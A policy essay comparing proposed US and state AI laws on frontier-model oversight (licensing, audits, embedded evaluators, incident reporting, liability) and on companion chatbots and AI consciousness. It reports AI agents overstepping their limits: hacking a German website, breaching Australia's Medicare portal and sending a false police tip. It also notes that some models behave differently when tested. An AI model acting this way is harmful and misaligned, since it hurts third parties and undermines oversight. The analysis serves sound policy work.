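States have moved the other way, although the laws they passed were weaker than first proposed. On 7 December 2026, Californian legislators introduced bills that would go well beyond disclosure (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker supports, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models to develop their successors. It would put into law much of what Amodei calls pacing. SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

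These bills are the best test of the prediction over the coming year. If only AB 1 passes, regulation will have grown as it has so far, through more reporting and checks. SB 27 would be the first American law to deliberately slow frontier development. California's new governor, who takes office in January, could veto it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. If it became law, the companies would have strong reason to ask Congress or the courts to override it.

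## Which forms of oversight could stop a dangerous system?

More reports and checks will make AI safer only if somebody can act on what they reveal. Four questions help to judge any form of oversight: what can the overseer see, when does it act, can it order a halt, and what follows if the company ignores it? The answers vary widely among the six main forms:

| Form | What the overseer sees | When it acts | Can it order a halt? | If the company ignores it |
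|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Test results and whatever the developer submits | Before release, or before internal use | Yes | Fines, court orders, sometimes prison |
| External audit | Records and controls | At intervals | Only through a regulator or court | Depends on who receives the findings |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, including unreleased models | During development | Not while they are guests | Bad publicity |
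| Incident reporting | What the company has noticed | After something goes wrong | No | Fines for late or missing reports |
| Whistleblower protection | What one employee knows | At any time | No | The employee can sue over retaliation |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Evidence in court, plus the insurer's own checks | After harm, though an insurer can act earlier | An insurer can refuse cover | Damages |

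### Licensing, and three bills that come close to it

Three bills in Congress would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft soon afterwards. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill with Jay Obernolte, based on the oversight part of their longer draft. Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

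| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What the government decides | Whether to approve each release | Whether a model meets federal safety standards | Whether to block a model, without binding federal standards |
| Internal use | Approval applies to release | Tests come before internal use too | Covers risks from AI that improves itself |
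| Speed of development | No direct limit | Regulator can set limits | No direct limit |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat |

The bills differ most when the regulator is overworked. Under MONITOR a company has to wait for approval, so a slow office delays the model, whereas a slow office that can only block releases lets the model through. Licensing can fail too, because officials with a backlog may approve models they have barely examined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that the testing requirement in a similar proposal would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

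SAFE goes furthest. Under it, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would resemble the offence in the British bill, except that an official would set the limit and could change it without a new law. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows what the limit should be, but an administration that disliked regulation could set no limit at all.

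The July version of FRONTIER would apply as soon as a developer began training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). PolicyRisk lists its penalties for defying an emergency order as civil fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take about an eighth of its revenue. The prospect of prison would probably worry its executives more than the fine.

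Licensing has failed in aviation, the model for Amodei's proposed regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and neither the agency nor the airlines fully understood a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second. An AI regulator would need a similar emergency power to halt the use of models it had wrongly approved.

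The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order works only on computers the company controls. It can't recall weights people have already downloaded or stop an agent that has copied itself elsewhere, so it depends on somebody noticing the danger early.

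The companies' support for a power to block models may be weaker than their public statements suggest. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Four months earlier, Amodei had asked for a government power to block unsafe releases. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A draft for private discussion may be only an opening offer, but legislators have good reason to compare a company's public statements with its lobbying.

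### External audit

Under the joint Obernolte-Trahan bill, private verifiers licensed by CAISI would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier thought a product was too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls this verification an "independent crash test of the products themselves", with CAISI and other officials deciding how much risk is acceptable.

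Hashim and colleagues say the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding standard. Under such a law, a verifier can report that a new model is better at hacking than the previous one, but somebody else must decide how much better is too much. A judge with no technical training might have to decide within a few days, while the company's lawyers argue that rivals already sell something similar.

Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said that aggressive audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern has some merit, because giving more outsiders access creates more ways for a model to be stolen, and a stolen model is itself dangerous. But auditors can examine models on the company's premises without taking copies, much as financial auditors read confidential contracts.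 AI safety groups quoted in the same article thought it riskier to do without verifiers.

### Embedded evaluators

An auditor who visits twice a year may miss a model that a company trains, uses and replaces between visits. Evaluators who stay at the company are more likely to see it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

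METR's six people at Anthropic can, at least in principle, follow up something they come across by chance, whereas OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope. The four organisations bring a wider range of skills, since Apollo tests models for deception and Goodfire studies what happens inside them, but a problem outside all four scopes may be no one's responsibility.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays. A request is weaker than a veto, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree. Delays matter because a warning about a model is much less useful after the launch. Outsiders could judge both arrangements better if each report stated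 how much the company had removed and how long a delay it had requested.

Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where access alone achieves little. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had legal powers that METR lacks, but they used those powers too slowly.

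SAFE would put government evaluators in this position and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff also argued that the law should require monitors inside every AI company, not just those that volunteer. California has proposed independent lab monitors and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

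### Incident reporting

OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for each other. The public learned of it in September, when Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, points out that this was in addition to the attack on Hugging Face. If other developers had known, they could have checked their own agents over the summer for similar behaviour.

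A duty to report would have helped only if the law counted the event as an incident. California's law covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, so it misses nearly all useful warnings. The longer draft by Trahan and Obernolte would not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A good definition would cover both loss of control without harm and this kind of deception.

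Companies also have to be willing to look for incidents. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, which rewards companies that monitor their agents badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related criticism that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement relies on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

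Aviation offers a partial remedy. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise people for honest mistakes they report promptly. An AI version could protect companies that report early and punish those that hide an incident or fail to keep the records needed to find one. It would work less well than in aviation because companies, unlike pilots, may have commercial reasons to keep incidents from competitors or investors.

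Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants the law to apply at an earlier stage. After the Hugging Face attack, he sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger before outsiders do, but they have a lot to lose by talking about it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, one of whom said, "I believe we were fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. An employee's account does not establish why the company dismissed them, but whistleblower protection would give a court the chance to find out and make the company explain itself under oath.

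Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A researcher who reports that a lawful training run looks dangerous may therefore have no protection. Legislators could fix this by protecting anyone who gives a reasonable warning of serious danger, whether or not the company has broken a law, and by naming an official who must investigate the warning.

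Protecting whistleblowers makes other forms of oversight work better, since a company is less likely to mislead an auditor when any of several hundred employees could safely contradict it. Even strong protection would not stop a model directly, because an employee can't order a halt. A court may also take years to compensate someone for being dismissed.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim would not have to show that anyone intended the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms would give other safety duties consequences, but adds that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. State legislators have mostly not tried to write one. After the controversy over California's SB 1047, they moved from liability towards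 transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm only if the company could pay the damages. Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 percent chance each year of doing $500 billion of damage, roughly the kind of attack Amodei fears. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the law required $10 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be only $100 million a year, or 2 percent of the expected harm. A precaution that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion but the premium by only $50 million.

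Shareholders would bear the losses above the insured amount until the company ran out of money. Anthropic might be unable to pay for the damage from such an attack, even though its stock market flotation in November valued it at $1.3 trillion, because that value would collapse if its agents had just crippled much of the internet. Compensation would also be impossible after human extinction.

Insurance can still help, because an insurer inspects before it sells a policy. If the law forbids operating without cover, an insurer's refusal can keep a system from operating. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and AI has produced very few. Nuclear power had the same problem. American plants have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, but Congress also capped what the industry must pay for one accident, now at about $16 billion. An AI law with a similar cap would leave the public to bear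 the worst losses.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages in small cases where the same conduct could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. If a $1 million accident had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, the company would owe up to $1 billion more. It would pay before any catastrophe happened, while the penalty could still change behaviour. The probability would be hard to establish, because expert witnesses on each side would give wildly different figures.

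Senators have discussed another way to apply liability sooner. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Courts usually examine this obligation, called a duty of care, only after somebody has been harmed.

### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police

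In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

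| Form | Medicare portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for release | Could have prevented it only if the agent was a new product and tests had revealed the behaviour | No help; Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 |
| Licence for internal use | Could have prevented it if OpenAI was running the agent and the licence limited its internet access | Could have prevented it, on the same condition |
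| External audit | Might have prevented it by finding weak controls beforehand | The same |
| Embedded evaluators | Could have detected it within days, if they were reading the agent's records | Less likely to detect it; one web form is easy to miss |
| Incident reporting | Could have shortened the government's wait once OpenAI knew | Could have shortened only the part of the delay after Anthropic knew |
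| Whistleblower protection | Could have revealed it if an employee knew and managers kept quiet | Little use until somebody noticed |
| Liability and insurance | Would only have punished it, and lightly | Would only have punished it, with almost no damages to pay |

After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a simple precaution and the most effective one against false tips. A model in a sealed test environment can write a false tip but can't send it to the police. A rule requiring that environment would have worked without anyone having to decide whether Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, was dangerous. The rule would be harder to apply to agents whose job is to use the internet. For those, a company could approve a list of websites or have a person confirm any step that submits information or opens an account.

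Neither incident shows that these forms of oversight would stop a much more capable system. Both agents left records that people eventually found, and neither seems to have done lasting damage. The incidents do show that outsiders can wait months to learn of an event at a leading company, even one that affects a government. The delay could come from poor monitoring, which calls for inspections, or from a decision to keep quiet, which calls for penalties.

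### Models that never go on sale

A licence that applies only to release lets a company use a model internally for months beforehand. During that time, the model might write most of the company's code, help train its successor and have access to the servers that hold its own weights. If the main danger is AI that improves itself or escapes, this period matters more than the release.

SAFE requires tests before internal deployment. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) already defined catastrophic risk to cover a model's development, storage and use, and Trahan's revision adds a category for risks from AI that improves itself. The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking can't stop a dangerous system, but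 it would let officials know when there is reason for concern.

"Internal deployment" is hard to define, because developers run a model many times while they are still training it. Testing every version deployed internally would also take far more people than testing only released models. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and eight specialists need six weeks to test each one. That takes 1,440 person-weeks, or about 31 full-time staff. If each company deployed a new version internally 50 times a year, the same tests would require about 260 staff, and engineers would have replaced most versions before their tests ended.

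Regulators could avoid this by basing the rule on what a model is allowed to do. A company could experiment freely in a sealed environment, but it would need approval before letting a model direct research without a person's agreement, change safety controls or access the internet. Embedded evaluators could check that the company kept to those permissions with each new version of a model. They would need complete records of the models' activity, and chip monitoring could help show whether the company was running anything missing from those records.

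### The limits of tests and auditors

All of this work needs people who understand frontier models but don't work for the companies that make them, and there are few such people. METR appears in both Anthropic's agreement and OpenAI's, and AI companies can easily outbid a regulator for the same specialists. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would create a market of private assessors almost from scratch. The institute suggests that a government team might be faster to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to inspect. That seems right for the largest models, provided that Congress funds salaries high enough to recruit the team. Private assessors make more sense for the thousands of companies that build products on those models.

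Private assessors also have a conflict of interest, because an assessor that fails a customer's model may not get the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims still rest on their own evaluations or on assessors they chose. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit assessors and fund their work.

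An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make a large difference. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe assigning auditors to some factories at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors have a harder job because there is no agreed way to measure danger, but the way they are paid can be changed before there is one.

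Some AI models behave differently when they are being tested, so a good result does not guarantee good behaviour in use. Evaluators can partly compensate by studying records of a model's real work and its internal activity, and regulators can require containment even for models that pass. Research on testing also needs public money. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme, partly to give Congress the data it needs for later rules.

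Time is the hardest constraint. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. If companies kept up today's pace of a significant improvement every three to six months, their systems would advance by three to six generations during those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027.

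SAFE would provide a partial remedy by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Congress could also make the incident reporting and containment requirements take effect sooner, since neither depends on a new testing office, and let CAISI update the technical standards without further legislation. Legislators can move quickly when they want to, as Trahan and Obernolte did when they turned part of their discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the website LessWrong.

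Passing a law is slower. All three bills, like the Sanders-Casar bill, will lapse in early January unless Congress acts first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even with every Democrat's support, a bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. The three bills' only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah, who said the companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

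## Oversight of AI that talks and acts like a person

Legislators have found it much easier to restrict AI that presents itself as a person than to restrict frontier models. California's rules on children's use of companion chatbots passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Senator Padilla's office in *A Victory for Children*. Even OpenAI supported the rules, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

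AI that talks and acts like a person raises three worries. It may deceive people or make them dependent on it, which calls for disclosure and limits on use. People may believe it has feelings it lacks, even when it is labelled as AI, so companies would have to change how they design it. Or it may really have feelings, in which case warning users would not help the system, and the question would be whether anyone should build it.

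### What the companion laws require

Five laws and one federal bill address deception and dependence:

| Law | Status | Telling users it is AI | Rules for children | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | In force since 5 November 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | None of their own | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | AI notice, and a reminder to take a break every three hours | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
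| China's measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Always | No virtual partners or relatives | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure of the service |
| California's Adam's Law | Starts 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July | Repeatedly in long chats with children | One hour per session and two hours a day, by default | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation |
| New York's 2026 law | Starts 1 January 2027 | No separate notice | Twelve "unsafe" features barred | $25,000 per violation |
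| GUARD Act | US Senate bill | At the start of every conversation | No AI companions under 18 | $250,000 per violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI that gives humanlike answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, even if nobody designed them as companions. New York's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), is narrower. It applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

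Both states forbid companies to offer a companion without a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm, which must include referring them to a crisis service. Adam's Law, which adds requirements for children, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. Lecher reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is a little weaker. When the threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a helpline. In China, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

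Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. It must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance, or claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. Only a parent can change the time limits. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most specialised companion apps.

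Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of the replacement rules do not apply until July. In the six months between, California will apparently not require break reminders for children.

China's rules also protect adults. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not design a service to replace real social interaction or induce addiction, and must let users leave easily. Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use the humanlike services that remain open to them.

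The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would go furthest, requiring companies to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved to be an adult. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), and it was awaiting a vote of the full Senate in late June. Like the other pending federal bills, it has until early January to pass. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill infringes free speech, takes the decision away from parents, and would deny children companions that act as tutors or coaches. Civil liberties groups also call its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. They have a point, since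 the definition includes chatbots that simulate "emotional interaction" and respond to a user's emotional disclosures, which might cover a homework assistant that comforted a pupil before an exam.

A company that negligently broke one rule of Adam's Law for 100,000 children could owe up to $5,000 per child, or $500 million in total. China's highest fine is tiny by comparison, but China can also impose the much heavier penalty of closing the service. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

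### Whether disclosure and limits change behaviour

Disclosure can greatly change how people respond to an AI they would otherwise mistake for a person. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, who were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from human staff or an AI voice. An AI that did not identify itself sold as well as experienced staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason not to disclose that a caller is an AI unless the law requires it.

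Users of companion apps generally know that they are talking to software. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), a study of 582 online posts about the companion app Replika by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, found that some users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt that they had to look after its needs. Such users learn nothing new from a notice every three hours that the companion isn't human. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have since argued that the notice could even harm isolated people by reminding them that their main source of comfort isn't human.

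*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT by text or by voice, and about personal or impersonal subjects. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way around.

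It is too early to have measured the effect of California's time limits, but research on phones and games suggests that the method of enforcement matters. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them a tool for limiting their own time on phone apps. Their use fell by about 16 percent, even though they could override the limits. China's compulsory limits on gaming look less effective. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after a 2019 rule that held minors to 90 minutes on most days, and found no fall in heavy gaming. Their data did not separate children from adults, so it could have hidden a fall among children, but children can also get around the limit by borrowing an adult's account.

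California requires age checks, which should make that harder. But the daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could legally spend two hours with each of three companies' chatbots.

A rule against specific tactics looks more promising than a timer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 farewells from companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with something manipulative, such as an appeal to guilt. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. Adam's Law requires companies to stop chatbots from discouraging children who want to take a break, and China's measures forbid using further conversation to hinder anyone from leaving. Either rule removes a cause of overuse without stopping a conversation that the user wants.

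### AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, worries more about what people come to believe about AI than about how long they talk to it. In *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025), he argues that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI" by combining features that mostly exist already: fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims to have experiences, a stable sense of self, and goals of its own. He thinks such an AI would show the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He expects that enough people would believe it was conscious to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which would divide society and distract it from people and animals that really can suffer. He therefore wants companies to stop encouraging this belief and to design AI that presents itself only as AI.

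Many people are already open to the idea that AI could be conscious. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67 percent of 300 Americans saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience, and those who used it more saw a greater possibility. One in five adults in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, thought that some existing AI was sentient.

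One objection to Suleyman's list is that it includes much of what makes an assistant useful. People want it to remember their allergies and plan a trip without constant instructions. Two months after the essay, Microsoft itself gave Copilot better memory and an animated character named Mico. A ban on the whole combination would be hard to draft, but a ban on claims of feeling would not be, because they add little to an assistant's usefulness. Adam's Law and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) already restrict these claims in conversations with children.

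Suleyman also calls research into the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous, which is harder to defend. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that conscious AI is a realistic possibility in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for consciousness. If they are wrong, the research could supply better reasons for telling the public that AI feels nothing. If developers train every model to deny having feelings, the denials provide no evidence either way. A model's claims to have feelings would not be much better evidence, since it learned to talk about feelings from people.

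Eric Schwitzgebel and Sebo offer a better general principle in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025): an AI should provoke emotional reactions that fit what it actually is. For today's chatbots, this mostly supports Suleyman's view, because few experts think there is good evidence that chatbots feel anything. But under the same principle, it would be wrong for a company to make a suffering system seem like a calculator.

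### AI that might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks researchers should avoid that situation altogether. *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Machines could become conscious, since nothing known rules it out.
2. A conscious machine could suffer if it had a model of itself, had negative states, and experienced those states as its own without being able to step back from them.
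3. Nobody has a theory that can reliably tell when a machine meets these conditions.
4. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could produce an enormous amount of suffering.
5. People have a duty not to risk creating great suffering without a compelling reason.

The fourth premise gives the argument much of its force. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering, and companies run 10 million copies of it. The expected number of suffering copies is 1,000, even though by far the most likely number is zero.

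Some scientists reject the first premise. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a computer running the right program would still feel nothing. Others want to reduce the uncertainty in the third premise. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system broadcasts information widely among its parts. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts.

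The fifth premise depends on giving suffering more weight than happiness. Someone who weighs them equally could answer that a moratorium might also prevent billions of happy digital lives. That reply seems weak while nobody can tell a happy digital life from a suffering one, because a developer would be gambling with somebody else's experience. A stronger, practical objection is that the ban's scope depends on what "knowingly" risking the creation of consciousness means. If nobody knows what produces consciousness, developers trying to build a better assistant don't knowingly risk creating it, and the ban might cover almost no commercial research. If mere possibility counted as knowledge, the ban might cover every frontier training run.

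In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 69 percent of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI. In 2025, Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed the milder approach that organisations should create conscious systems only if this would help people understand consciousness or its risks, and should proceed in stages with controls on the work. Organisations could follow this proposal now, but its effect would depend on their good faith.

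### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have passed or considered laws on AI's legal status. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to plants, bodies of water and the weather. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare all AI "nonsentient", bar it from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and make the humans responsible for an AI liable for the harm it causes.

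Liability is a good reason for such laws, since a company could otherwise try to blame an AI that has no money. But legal personhood has little to do with feelings. Corporations are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and cruelty laws protect dogs without making them legal persons. A state that denies AI personhood could therefore still adopt Metzinger's moratorium. It could also let companies build systems that suffer, because none of these laws restricts what anyone may create. Ohio's declaration goes further than it needs to. A statute cannot make a machine incapable of suffering, and the declaration might discourage officials from looking at new evidence.

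### A customer-service voice named Maya

Suppose an airline answers its telephones with an AI voice named Maya. It mentions a childhood in Ohio and an elderly dog, remembers earlier calls, and sounds upset when a caller has to rebook for a funeral. Whether this is legal depends surprisingly often on what else it can talk about:

| Rule | Maya can discuss only flights | Maya can discuss anything |
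|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | Exempt | Probably exempt, if the airline uses it only for customer service |
| New York's 2025 law | Exempt | Probably exempt, on the same condition |
| New York's 2026 law | Exempt | Backstory illegal unless an age check shows that the caller is an adult |
| China's measures | Exempt | Covered only if it offers continuing emotional interaction |
| GUARD Act | Exempt | Must identify itself as AI; might also count as a companion |
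| EU AI Act | Must identify itself as AI | Must identify itself as AI |

New York's 2026 law has the oddest result, because it lets Maya tell a ten-year-old that it is human as long as it can discuss only flights. If Maya can respond on other topics, the airline loses the customer-service exemption, and Maya's claimed childhood and dog become "unsafe" features. To keep them, the airline would have to check every caller's age. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes these checks as using multiple methods, at least one of which must not rely on government identification. The airline would surely remove the features instead.

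The exemptions make sense if the concern is dependence, because few people grow attached to an airline's booking line, but they make much less sense for deception, as Luo's sales calls show. The EU's rule handles Maya best because it applies to AI that deals directly with people, whatever its purpose, unless it is already obvious that they are dealing with AI. The airline could keep the name, which deceives nobody once the voice has said it is an AI. The backstory would still encourage callers to imagine a life behind the voice, so anyone who shares Suleyman's worry would want a separate rule against backstories.

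### What makes a narrow ban workable

Regulators can enforce such rules without satellites or chip registers. An investigator can open an account as a 14-year-old, say goodbye 50 times and record the answers. If the chatbot claims to be lonely, the recording is evidence, and the company can change the product within days. Companies can also remove whole features, as Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, did in November 2025 when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s.

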